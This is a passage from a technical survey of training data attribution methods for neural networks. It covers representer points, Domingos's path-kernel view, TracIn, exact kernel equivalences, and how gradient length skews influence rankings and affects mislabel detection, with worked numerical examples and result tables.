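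The theorem also covers the nuclear norm, a penalty that favours low-rank matrices and is used in recommender systems. A predicted film rating can then be split among other users' ratings of the same film, or among the same user's ratings of other films. Both splits add up exactly to the prediction, so exactness alone doesn't identify one correct attribution. Tsai, Yu and colleagues merge the two lists of scores. They also apply the formula to recommenders trained without the penalty, by assuming that training itself has a similar effect. On video-game reviews, removing the highest-scoring ratings lowered one such model's predictions by 0.18, compared with 0.12 for a fast version of influence functions and 0.07 for random removal.

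### Beyond the last layer and the final model

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar address two other objections: that representer points ignore every layer but the last, and that they need a stationary point. They start from a list of axioms for an attribution score. One, for example, requires that a training example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. Another requires that multiplying the scores around a cycle of examples gives the same result in both directions. They prove that a score satisfies five such axioms exactly when it has the form

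score(z_i, z') = α_i K(z_i, z')

where α_i doesn't depend on the query, and K is a kernel, a symmetric similarity measure that works like a dot product. They call such scores generalized representers.

It is hard to see why anyone should insist on the cycle axiom for its own sake, and the theorem leaves both α and K open. TracInCP doesn't quite fit the form either, because it adds up products from several checkpoints, each with its own kernel. The more useful result is that α and K can be chosen separately. Representer points use last-layer features for K. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar also try the dot product of output gradients over all the layers, which is the neural tangent kernel of the final network. For α, they propose adding up an example's contributions while the model trains:

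α_i = −Σ (η_t/b) ∂ℓ_i/∂f_i, over the steps t whose batch contained z_i

This requires no refit, penalty or stationary point. For a model with a single output, it needs only one running total per example. But it combines weights accumulated throughout training with a kernel taken at the end, so the terms no longer add up exactly to the network's score.

They tested the variants on four two-class tasks with small networks. For each query, they removed up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that had the most negative scores, and retrained. The table shows the average rise in the query's output score, where higher is better.

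| Task | Representer points | Last-layer features, α summed over training | Output gradients, α summed over training | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 | 4.20 |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 2.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| News topics | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 2.18 |

Changing only α and keeping the last-layer features gave most of the improvement over representer points on every task except the photos. This suggests that much of the original method's weakness came from taking its weights from a refit at the end of training, when most residuals are small. Using all the layers helped most on the photos and the toxic comments. TracInCP did best on the digits, but it requires stored checkpoints.

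All of these extensions still explain a score. To explain a loss instead, we have to combine the values for the different classes using the query's residual.

### Recent uses

Representer points now serve mainly as a baseline. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* and *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) both include them in their comparisons. The underlying idea has had more success in explaining models that are linear from the start, because the theorem then applies without a refit.

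In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), Nolting, Schild and colleagues studied a network trained to recognise individual gorillas. They fitted a linear classifier to its activations to predict each animal's sex, and used representer values to see how much each training photo contributed to the classifier's weights. Young adult males, whose sex is harder to judge by eye, contributed more than their share. Yet removing all the photos of any one gorilla and refitting hardly changed the classifier's accuracy on new animals. A representer value therefore measures an example's contribution to the existing weights, not the effect of removing it.

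*TICDA* (2026) deals with models that make predictions about tabular data by reading labelled rows as part of the input. These rows never change the model's parameters, so the usual attribution methods don't apply. TICDA therefore fits a linear model with an L2 penalty to the network's internal representations of the rows, so that every row contributes to the linear model's weights.

In language models, the classes are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied the theorem to a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, trained on 2.37 million examples of a text prefix and its next token. The paper defines a support sample as an example whose residual for some token is at least 0.9 in absolute value, and 54% of the examples met this definition.

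The token "hens" had only ten support samples. In five of them "hens" was the correct next token, and in the other five, the inhibitory examples, the model wrongly predicted it. Subtracting the terms of the first five from the last layer raised the loss on "hens" from 0.24 to 16.73 and barely changed the average loss over all the training data. Subtracting the terms of the inhibitory examples lowered the loss on "hens" to zero but raised the average loss from 3.28 to 4.75.

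Li and colleagues also retrained the whole model on the support samples alone. Its test loss was 6.57, compared with 5.47 when trained on a random subset of the same size and 5.08 on the full data. The examples with small weights in the last layer were evidently important for training the layers below it, which are held fixed when representer values are computed.

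## In what sense is a trained network a kernel machine?

Representer points divide a network's output among its training examples, but they use only the last layer. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that a similar division exists for the whole network, whatever its architecture. A kernel machine is a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

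f(x') = Σ a_i K(x_i, x') + b

Here x' is the query's input, x_i is the input of training example i, and K is a kernel, a symmetric, dot-product-like similarity as in generalized representers. The original representer sum has this form, where K is the dot product of last-layer features and b is zero.

A formula of this shape is a kernel machine only if the weights a_i and the constant b are the same for every query. People usually choose a kernel machine's K by hand and then fit the weights, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* Nobody chooses a K for a neural network, so the measure of similarity must come from the network itself.

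### Similarity as the side effect of a step

Charpiat's group, whose output-gradient comparison appeared earlier, derive such a measure from a small thought experiment. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output on x with respect to the parameters, and suppose for now that the network has a single output. To raise the output on x by a small amount ε, the shortest sufficient parameter change is ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². As Charpiat and colleagues show, this also raises the output on another input x' by about

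ε ∇f(x)·∇f(x') / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If the fraction is large, the network can hardly change its output on x without changing its output on x'. The measure isn't symmetric. With gradients (1, 0) for x and (2, 2) for x', raising the output on x by 0.1 raises the output on x' by 0.2, but raising the output on x' by 0.1 raises the output on x by only 0.025. The symmetric versions are the dot product of the two gradients, which is 2 here, and their cosine, which is 0.71.

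Charpiat and colleagues prove that if a network's last layer is linear, two inputs whose gradients have a cosine of 1 must have the same output. The output's derivative with respect to the last layer's bias is 1 for every input, so two gradients that point in the same direction must be equal. The derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the activations entering that layer, so those activations are equal too, and so are the outputs.

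The gradient also contains information about the earlier layers. Its entry for each weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, times the sensitivity of the output to the neuron that the weight feeds. The dot product of two gradients therefore compares activations throughout the network and emphasizes those that affect the output. Other measures of image similarity also compare activations, but their designers have to choose how much each layer counts.

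### Adding up similarity over training

This similarity describes the network at one moment. Domingos adds it up over training to account for the final output. He assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the parameters move along a smooth curve. If the training loss is the sum of the examples' losses, then

dθ/dt = −Σ g_i

By the chain rule, the output on the query changes at the rate ∇f(x')·dθ/dt. Each loss gradient g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, ℓ'_i, times the output gradient ∇f(x_i). Writing k_t(x_i, x') for the dot product ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x') at time t, we get

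df(x')/dt = −Σ ℓ'_i k_t(x_i, x')

Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

f_T(x') = f_0(x') − Σ ∫ ℓ'_i k_t(x_i, x') dt

The network's final output on a query is its starting output plus one term per training example. An example's term is large if the model's error on that example was large at times during training when the example's output gradient was similar to the query's.

Domingos calls the integral of k_t alone the path kernel:

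K_path(x_i, x') = ∫ k_t(x_i, x') dt

Domingos multiplies and divides each term by K_path to get the form of a kernel machine. The weight a_i is then the average of −ℓ'_i over training, weighted by k_t, and b is the initial output f_0(x').

The smallest case has one parameter and one training example. Let the model be f = wx, the training example (1, 1) and the loss half the squared error, with w starting at 0. The loss derivative on the training example is w − 1, so gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1 − w, and w = 1 − e^(−t). At x = 2, the trained model outputs 2(1 − e^(−t)).

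The output gradient of this model is simply x, so the kernel between the inputs 1 and 2 is always 2. The loss derivative at time s is −e^(−s), and the starting output is 0. The kernel sum is therefore

∫ 2e^(−s) ds = 2(1 − e^(−t)), integrating from 0 to t

which is the model's output. In Domingos's form, the path kernel is 2t and the weight is (1 − e^(−t))/t, and their product is the same.

### TracIn as a discretised path kernel

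The same derivation works for the query's loss. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "loss path kernel" for the integral of the loss-gradient dot product g_i·g' over training. When the training loss is an average over n examples, the final loss on z' is the starting loss on z' minus 1/n times the sum of these integrals.

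TracIn replaces the integral with a sum over steps of length η. For a network with one output, each of its terms is

η g_i·g' = η ℓ'_i ℓ'(z') k_t(x_i, x')

where ℓ'(z') is the derivative of the query's loss with respect to its output. TracIn is therefore a discretised path kernel in which the derivatives of both losses weight every moment of training. If the model's outputs on both examples are too low, both derivatives are negative, and a positive k_t makes the training example a proponent.

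*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) writes TracIn for any target function by replacing g' with the target's gradient. If the target is the output f(x'), each term becomes η ℓ'_i k_t(x_i, x'), which is one step of Domingos's sum.

The accuracy of the sum depends on whether the target is the output or the loss. In the one-parameter model, a first step with η = 0.5 moves w from 0 to 0.5 and the output at x = 2 from 0 to 1, exactly as the kernel term predicts. But if the query's label is 2, TracIn predicts that its loss falls by 2, and it falls by only 1.5, because the loss is not linear in w as the output is.

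### When the kernel stays fixed

The neural tangent kernel is k_t at the start of training. Researchers use it mainly to study extremely wide networks, whose parameters hardly move from their starting values during training. The output gradients then hardly change either, so the network behaves like a linear function of its parameters and k_t stays at k_0. The kernel comes out of the integral:

f_T(x') = f_0(x') + Σ a_i k_0(x_i, x'), where a_i = −∫ ℓ'_i dt

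Now the weights are the same for every query. Apart from the starting output, this is an ordinary kernel machine, and we could write down its kernel before training begins. *TRAK* (2023), a later attribution method, uses random projections to reduce the computation needed for a kernel of this kind.

The name can cause confusion because Courtois and colleagues also use it for the moving kernel k_t. The difference between a fixed and a moving kernel matters because the kernel of a network of ordinary width does change during training. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the best networks beat their fixed-kernel counterparts by a wide margin, which suggests that changes in the kernel are an important part of what they learn.

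### Do the weights depend on the query?

In Domingos's formula, the coefficients on the training examples depend on the test input, as he notes in a remark after the proof. Suppose a training example's loss derivative is −1 in the first half of training and −0.2 in the second. Its coefficient is minus the average of these derivatives, weighted by the similarity between its gradient and the test input's, so the coefficient depends on how similar the two gradients are in each half.

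| Query | k_t, first half | k_t, second half | Path kernel | Contribution to the output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2.4 | undefined |

The training example has the same path-kernel similarity to A and B, but it contributes twice as much to A. For C, the similarities cancel to zero but the contribution is nonzero, so no weight multiplied by the kernel gives the right answer. The integral is correct in all three cases, and the problem comes only from splitting it into a weight and a kernel.

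If a_i and b can depend on the query, we can write *any* function in this form by setting every a_i to zero and b(x') to the function itself, which is a serious objection to the title of Domingos's paper. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it a matter of discussion whether such models form a broader class than kernel machines. Courtois and colleagues suggest stopping at the integral, and point out that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment.

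Domingos also mentions a version with constant weights, which moves ℓ'_i into the kernel. The kernel is then no longer symmetric, because it depends on the training example's loss derivative but not the query's. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) tries to repair this version for the case where each example's loss derivative keeps the same sign throughout training. The weights are then 1 or −1, and the kernel is an integral of |ℓ'_i| k_t. But |ℓ'_i| differs between training examples, so each example in effect has its own kernel, and the sum is still not a single kernel machine.

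Domingos also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of the data, arguing that the features are all gradients of a predefined function and that training only selects from them. That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The function is fixed in advance, but its gradients depend on the parameters, and the training data determine how the parameters change.

We also can't tell from the theorem how well a network will extrapolate. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to fill in the outlines of shapes. It was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in training, but failed on a more complicated one. They take this as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate.

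But they also trained networks on a one-dimensional version, in which the right answer at each position is whether the number of ones so far is odd. One design, trained on strings with 10 ones, had an error of 10⁻⁷ on strings with 20. Small changes to the design stopped it from learning the rule. Since a path-kernel sum describes both the successful and unsuccessful networks, it can't explain the difference by itself.

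### Training in finite steps

Real training takes discrete steps, which the smooth curve of gradient flow only approximates. In the one-parameter model, two steps with η = 0.5 bring w to 0.75 and the output at x = 2 to 1.5. Gradient flow for the same total time gives an output of 1.264.

Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over the actual steps and show that the error is of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. For linear regression the error is zero, and here the two terms, 1 and 0.5, add up to 1.5. For other models, the sum is only approximate because the gradient of the output changes during each step.

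Guo, He and Morel (2026) derive the next correction in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*. They keep the smooth curve but adjust it for the step size, which adds a term scaled by η/2 with the kernel ∇f(x_i)·H·∇f(x'), where H is the Hessian. In the one-parameter model, this raises the answer from 1.264 to 1.427, about 70% of the way to 1.5. The correction does not turn the path kernel into an influence function, because it gives more weight to directions of high curvature, whereas influence functions give them less.

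*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) eliminates the error. Within a step, the parameters move in a straight line, and the training gradients at the start of the step determine its direction. The method therefore keeps those gradients fixed and averages only the query's output gradient along the line.

The model f = w²x shows why this is exact. The training example is again (1, 1), the loss is half the squared error, and w starts at 0.5. The training output is 0.25, the loss derivative is −0.75 and the output gradient is 2wx = 1. With η = 0.4, the step moves w to 0.8, and the output at x = 2 rises by 0.78, from 0.5 to 1.28. The query's output gradient is 2 at the start of the step, which would give a rise of 0.4 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.6. But the gradient grows to 3.2 by the end of the step, and using its average of 2.6 gives the actual rise,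 0.4 × 0.75 × 2.6 = 0.78.

This gives one kernel machine per step. To merge them into one, Bell and colleagues need loss derivatives that stay constant during training. For classifiers, they get these by treating the final log-softmax, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the right label, so its derivative is always −1 for that output and 0 for the others. This doesn't work for squared error, whose derivative changes as the model learns.

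This answers the objection about the weights, but it has drawbacks. The residuals are now part of the kernel, because the gradient of the right label's log-probability is −g. The kernel also treats the same input differently depending on whether it is a training example or a query. It depends on the whole training run, so nobody can know it before training the network. And b is constant only if the network starts with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The result meets the formal definition, but it is far from the usual idea of a kernel machine as a simpler alternative to a network.

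Their experiments tested whether a computer can calculate the sum accurately. They trained a small network on 3,000 data points from three overlapping clusters and approximated each average using 100 points along the training step. The kernel sum matched the network's outputs to within machine precision. For an image network trained on handwritten digits, using only the gradient at the start of each step gave a clear mismatch, while using 200 points per step gave a close match. This is evidence that ordinary training steps can be too large for the simpler formula. As with the refitted representer model, a matching total gives little information about the individual terms.

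The terms were not easy to interpret. In the cluster experiment, a training point's kernel value was not proportional to its distance from the query, and points near the boundaries between classes had slightly more weight than others in their class. Bell and colleagues conclude that most of the contributions reflect a general change in the network's internal representation, so a training example with a large term need not look like the query. A later thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), generalises the method and uses it to detect inputs unlike the training data.

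### Exact sums for Adam and larger models

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sum to mini-batches, momentum and AdamW. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. With momentum, an example keeps contributing to updates after the step that used it. Weight decay has a separate term that isn't assigned to any training example. The sum treats Adam's √v as given, although past examples helped to set it, so even though the total is exact, dividing it among the examples still involves a choice.

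With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every classification by three small networks. With 10 points, it matched only 75% of the answers from a transformer trained on modular addition. Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to the language model EuroLLM-1.7B. They simulated one training step from each of 37 saved checkpoints and explained the resulting change in loss on an unseen batch. The average change was −0.0006, and the sum reproduced it with an average error of less than 0.0000001. The arithmetic therefore works for a model of that size, but it explains only the simulated steps, not the original training on 4 trillion tokens.

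For stochastic training, the first of the two papers by Guo and colleagues describes the *expected* output, averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Eichin and colleagues instead account for one actual run, with the data order it happened to use.

### Why a term is not the effect of removal

An exact account of one training run does not tell us how a different run would have gone. We can work through the earlier case of duplicate training examples in the one-parameter model. Suppose the training set contains two copies of (1, 1). The parameter then follows w = 1 − e^(−2t), and at t = 5 the output at x = 2 is 1.9999. The kernel sum attributes half of this, about 1, to each copy.

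If we delete one copy and retrain for the same time, the output is 1.9865, a change of only 0.013, or about 1/75 of the deleted copy's term. The other copy's error now shrinks more slowly, so its contribution rises from about 1 to almost 2. Deleting an example changes the training path, which changes the loss derivatives and kernel values in all the other terms. Subtracting the deleted example's term doesn't account for these changes.

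Chen and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow on a convex training loss, replacing one of n training examples moves the parameters by at most 2Lt/n after time t, where L is an upper limit on the gradient norms. For a non-convex loss, such as a deep network's, their bound grows exponentially with t. These bounds describe worst cases, and real networks may be much more stable, but the path-kernel formula doesn't guarantee this.

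Eichin and colleagues tested how well their exact scores predict the outputs of retrained models, though they stress that the scores describe one run and not the effect of changing the data. They retrained an image classifier on random halves of its data and calculated the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. It was 0.06 for the exact scores and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. On handwritten digits, the exact scores performed about as well as TracIn. TRAK beat both except when the retrained models left out only 0.1% of the data, in which case the exact scores did best. None of the methods did well, so these experiments are a poor guide to which is best, but making the sum exact clearly did not make it a good predictor of retraining.

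## Why do the same unusual examples rank high for so many queries?

Rearranging the definition of the gradient cosine shows how much the length of a gradient matters:

g·g' = ‖g‖ ‖g'‖ cos(g, g')

For a given query, ‖g'‖ is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking. Examples are ranked by ‖g‖ times the cosine, so one with a large gradient can rank high despite a poor match in direction.

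Suppose the query's gradient is g' = (1, 0). A training example with gradient (0.1, 0) points in the same direction and scores 0.1. An outlier with gradient (0.5, 5) is almost at right angles to the query, with a cosine of about 0.1, but it scores 0.5 because its gradient has a length of about 5. The outlier also scores higher than an example with a perfectly aligned gradient of length 0.1 on any query whose gradient is within about 89 degrees of the outlier's. On most of the remaining queries, the outlier has the most negative score, which makes it the strongest opponent.

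This example has only two dimensions. With a million parameters, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.001, so an outlier's randomly directed gradient would have to be about a thousand times as long as a perfectly aligned gradient to get the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that gradient lengths can in fact vary by several orders of magnitude within a training set, and that wrongly predicted or abnormal examples therefore commonly look influential for every query.

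*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same problem with influence functions, where mislabelled or atypical images tend to rank high for many queries. When Wei and colleagues trained a finished model further on film reviews, the same two training examples were the most influential for almost every query they examined. This suggests that the repetition at least partly reflects real influence, since a training step on an example with a large gradient can change the loss on many queries.

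The inverse Hessian in influence functions doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. It magnifies gradients in directions where the training loss is flat, including directions that matter to only a few unusual examples. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.1). An ordinary example with gradient (0.1, 0) has a dot product of 0.1 with the query, and an outlier with gradient (0.5, 5) has a dot product of 1. Including the inverse Hessian leaves the ordinary example's score at 0.1 but raises the outlier's to 50.5.

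### Where long gradients come from

By the chain rule, every loss gradient contains the model's prediction error as a factor. In the simplest classifier, the gradient's length is ‖r‖‖x‖, the size of the error times the size of the input. With two classes, ‖r‖ is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. So late in training in the earlier logistic regression, a copy of z with the wrong label would have a gradient about 150 times as long as z's. The ratio grows as the model becomes more confident, from 99 when the right label gets a probability of 0.99 to 999 when it gets 0.999.

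Mislabelled examples have large gradients because similar examples with correct labels train the model to predict a different label. Rare examples often have large gradients too, because the training set contains few similar examples to help the model fit them.

A mislabelled example can even be a strong proponent of a correct prediction. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) describes a correctly labelled handwritten 5, one of whose strong proponents was a different digit mislabelled as 5. The two examples share a label, so their errors point in similar directions, and the model's large error on the mislabelled one gives it a large gradient.

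The length of an example also matters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that scores that keep gradient magnitude often retrieve long, irrelevant texts. Xia and colleagues found the opposite bias in LESS, towards short responses. The difference may depend on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens, since a sum grows with length, while in an average the gradients of many tokens partly cancel.

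Examples that the model has learned well, by contrast, rarely rank high, even if they caused the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the "low-loss penalty" in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), where it hides training examples that an attacker planted.

### Does the top-ranked example resemble the query?

Hanawa and colleagues used three minimum requirements to test whether these scores can support explanations such as "this is a cat because similar training images were cats".

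- **Model randomisation test.** They rank the training examples for a query twice, using a trained model and one with random parameters. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero, since otherwise the score hardly depends on what the model has learned.
- **Identical class test.** The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicts for the query.
- **Identical subclass test.** They randomly merge the original classes into two groups and train a model to tell the groups apart. If one group contains cats and trucks, the top-ranked example for a cat should still be a cat.

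The six datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photos, questions, news articles and two tables of numerical features. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks with up to 2.2 million parameters. Hanawa and colleagues repeated each test ten times with 500 queries. The table shows the average share of queries that passed.

| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
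|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The randomisation test is easy to pass, because random scores would also pass it. The other two tests gave more striking results. With a small network trained on CIFAR-10, influence functions chose an example of the right class for only 10% of queries, the same rate as random choice among ten classes. Influence functions and the dot product chose only from the few training photos with very long gradients, and the same photos came up for queries of different classes.

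Hanawa and colleagues give a condition under which this must happen. Let g_i be the gradient of the example we would like to see first, and g_j that of an unwanted one. The unwanted example ranks higher whenever

‖g_i‖ < ‖g_j‖ cos(g', g_j)

The wanted example's score is at most ‖g'‖‖g_i‖, reached only when it is perfectly aligned with the query. If the condition holds, the unwanted example's score exceeds this maximum. In the example with g' = (1, 0), the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because wanted examples are rarely perfectly aligned and so usually score below the maximum. The condition also applies to influence functions if we replace each gradient g with H^(−1/2)g.

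The results for individual models are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the dot product passed the identical class test for 71% of queries with a 72%-accurate network, but for only 26% with a larger, 89%-accurate network. On digits, it passed for 30% of queries with a 98%-accurate network. A more accurate model usually fits most of its training examples closely, so the few it still gets wrong have much larger gradients than the rest. The dot product may therefore become less useful for finding similar examples as the model improves.

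### How much of the result is built in?

From these results, Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine for explanations based on similar examples. But its near-perfect result on the identical class test comes partly from how the measure works. For logistic regression, they show that

cos(g, g') = cos(r, r') cos(x, x')

The cosine of the errors depends heavily on the labels. Suppose a model gives a query probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for classes A, B and C. If the query's label is A, its error is (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). A training example labelled A with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an error of (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), and the cosine between the two errors is 0.96. For a training example labelled B with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the cosine with the query's error is −0.72. If no input has negative entries, the example labelled B cannot get a positive score,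 even if its input is identical to the query's.

With two classes, the error cosine is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. A method that picked a random training example with the predicted label would also pass the identical class test every time, without explaining anything about the query. Hidden-layer similarity does not use the training labels, so its score of 0.888 is harder to achieve than the comparison with 0.996 suggests.

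The identical subclass test is more informative because matching the two group labels is not enough to pass it. Hanawa and colleagues report that the cosine of the errors alone does no better than chance on this test. For logistic regression, all training examples in the right group have an error cosine of 1, so the gradient cosine ranks them by the similarity of their inputs. On CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine passed for 39% of queries, compared with 31% for the cosine of raw inputs. Apart from the effect of bias terms, this gain comes from using the labels to exclude the other group.

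The averages in the table also cover different sets of models. The gradient cosine's average of 0.753 includes six logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers. On the seven neural networks alone, the gradient cosine's average pass rate on the subclass test is about 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 for the cosine of all hidden layers.

Hanawa and colleagues reject the hidden-layer measure because it failed the randomisation test on some datasets. On digits, for example, its rankings from trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78. On CIFAR-10, however, the correlation was below 0.1, and with the larger network the hidden-layer measure passed the subclass test for 71% of queries, compared with 54% for the gradient cosine. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the gradient cosine is always the best similarity measure.

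The subclass test shows that gradient length is a serious problem. Gradient cosine beat the dot product for all 13 combinations of model and dataset, often by a factor of about two. The two scores use the same gradients and differ only in whether they include the lengths, so this comparison isolates the effect of length much better than the one with hidden layers.

### Why self-influence finds wrong labels

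Long gradients are useful if the aim is to find unusual examples. When z and z' are the same example, the TracIn score becomes

TracInCP(z, z) = Σ η_i ‖g_i‖², over the checkpoints i

Garima and colleagues used this self-influence to find wrong labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd connect it with memorisation, because a large network often learns a bad example individually rather than through what the example shares with others.

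But success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that a method explains individual predictions well. Self-influence, which is used to find wrong labels, depends on the length of an example's gradient and not on its direction. A method could therefore get every direction wrong and still find wrong labels, as long as it got the lengths right. For example, the training gradients (0.5, 5) and (5, 0.5) both have a squared length of 25.25, but their dot products with the query gradient (1, 0) are 0.5 and 5.

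Gradient cosine did best in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, but its self-influence scores cannot be used to rank suspect labels. The cosine of any nonzero gradient with itself is 1, so every training example gets the same score. TracIn's success with altered labels in CIFAR-10 is therefore mainly evidence that gradient length is a good sign of a wrong label.

Gradient length is an imperfect guide even to wrong labels. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) notes that a mislabelled example's gradient may be shorter than the gradients of clean examples, even when it points in the opposite direction. This can happen when a network has memorised the wrong label, because its error on that example is then close to zero.

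### Looking for unusual gradients on purpose

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, turn the problem into a method for cleaning training data. They start from the influence function for a whole validation set, which scores a training example as G'·H⁻¹g, where G' is the sum of the validation gradients, H is the Hessian and g is the training example's gradient. Only g differs between training examples. They also assume that most examples help a trained model and a small minority harm it. They therefore hypothesize that an outlier detector can find the harmful minority from the gradients alone, without the Hessian.

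The method has four steps:

1. Train a model and calculate each training example's gradient, usually for the last layer only.
2. Run an outlier detector on these gradients.
3. Remove a fixed share of the training set, 5% in the main image experiments, starting with the most unusual gradients.
4. Retrain the model on the rest.

Chhabra and colleagues try three detectors. Two flag the longest gradients, one measuring length by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) and the other by the L2 norm. The L2 version ranks examples in the same order as TracIn self-influence calculated from one checkpoint. The third is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen gradient entries and treats a point that is isolated after only a few splits as a probable outlier. Because it splits on individual entries, it can use a gradient's direction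 as well as its length.

The hypothesis doesn't follow from the influence formula. Training examples with gradients (0.5, 5) and (−0.5, −5) are equally unusual, but their scores always have opposite signs, so if one is harmful, the other is helpful. The assumption that harmful examples are a minority may not hold either. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the training gradients sum to zero, and so do the influence scores. A few very harmful examples could balance many slightly helpful ones, but the reverse is also possible. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

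One experiment used a small network and 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabelled. A detector that flagged nothing would have classified 92% of the points correctly as clean or mislabelled. The norm-based detectors scored 98%, the isolation forest 96%, influence functions with an exact Hessian 90%, and TracIn from the last checkpoint 82%.

Removing the examples flagged by the isolation forest and retraining raised test accuracy from 90% to 96%. Doing the same with the norm-based detectors lowered it to 87%, although they had found the wrong labels more accurately. The test set had only 100 points, so the drop is three test points and may be chance.

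A larger experiment used photos that human annotators had mislabelled, which is more realistic than flipping labels at random. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-34 image classifier in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Label probability" is a simple method that selects examples whose given label gets a low probability.

| Examples removed by | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
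|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Label probability | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
| L1 norm | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| L2 norm | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

A norm-based detector did best in every column, though not always the same one, and its lead over label probability was always less than a percentage point. The lead also depended on how much data was removed. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, TracIn scored 84.49 when 12.5% of the data was removed instead of 5%, slightly more than any of the three outlier detectors. The norm-based detectors have a clearer advantage in speed over second-order methods. On CIFAR-10, the L2 version took less than a second, while a standard approximation to influence functions took about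 24 seconds.

Another weakness of the comparison with TracIn is that Chhabra and colleagues kept the test set hidden and calculated influence on the training set. Once a model has converged, its training gradients sum to almost zero, so TracIn's total score for each example may be mostly noise. TracIn might have done better with a separate set of clean validation examples.

Chhabra and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 2 13B, which they fine-tuned on 900 prompts from ten types of task. It perfectly matched test prompts to training prompts of the same type, whereas TracIn did much worse on mathematical problems. But they trained a separate isolation forest on each task type's gradients and scored the test prompts with each forest. This identifies the type of a new prompt but doesn't rank individual training examples, so the perfect result isn't evidence that unusual gradients explain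 individual predictions.

The user also has to decide how many examples to remove, and Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose. They add that the method may be less useful on very clean data. It could even do harm there, because the longest gradients would come mainly from rare or difficult examples with correct labels, and a fixed 5% budget would still remove them.

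## What does removing the gradient norm fix, and what does it distort?

Dividing by gradient length helped a lot in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. But there is more than one length to divide by, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two examples.

### Limiting an example's effect on the whole model

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, start from influence functions. An outlier changes the parameters a lot, so it affects predictions on many inputs, and the query is just one of them. Barshan and colleagues look instead for examples whose effect on the query is large relative to their effect on the model. They give every training example the same budget of parameter change, δ, and ask which one could change the query's loss most:

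maximise |ℓ(θ_ε, z') − ℓ(θ, z')| over z and ε, subject to ‖θ_ε − θ‖ ≤ δ

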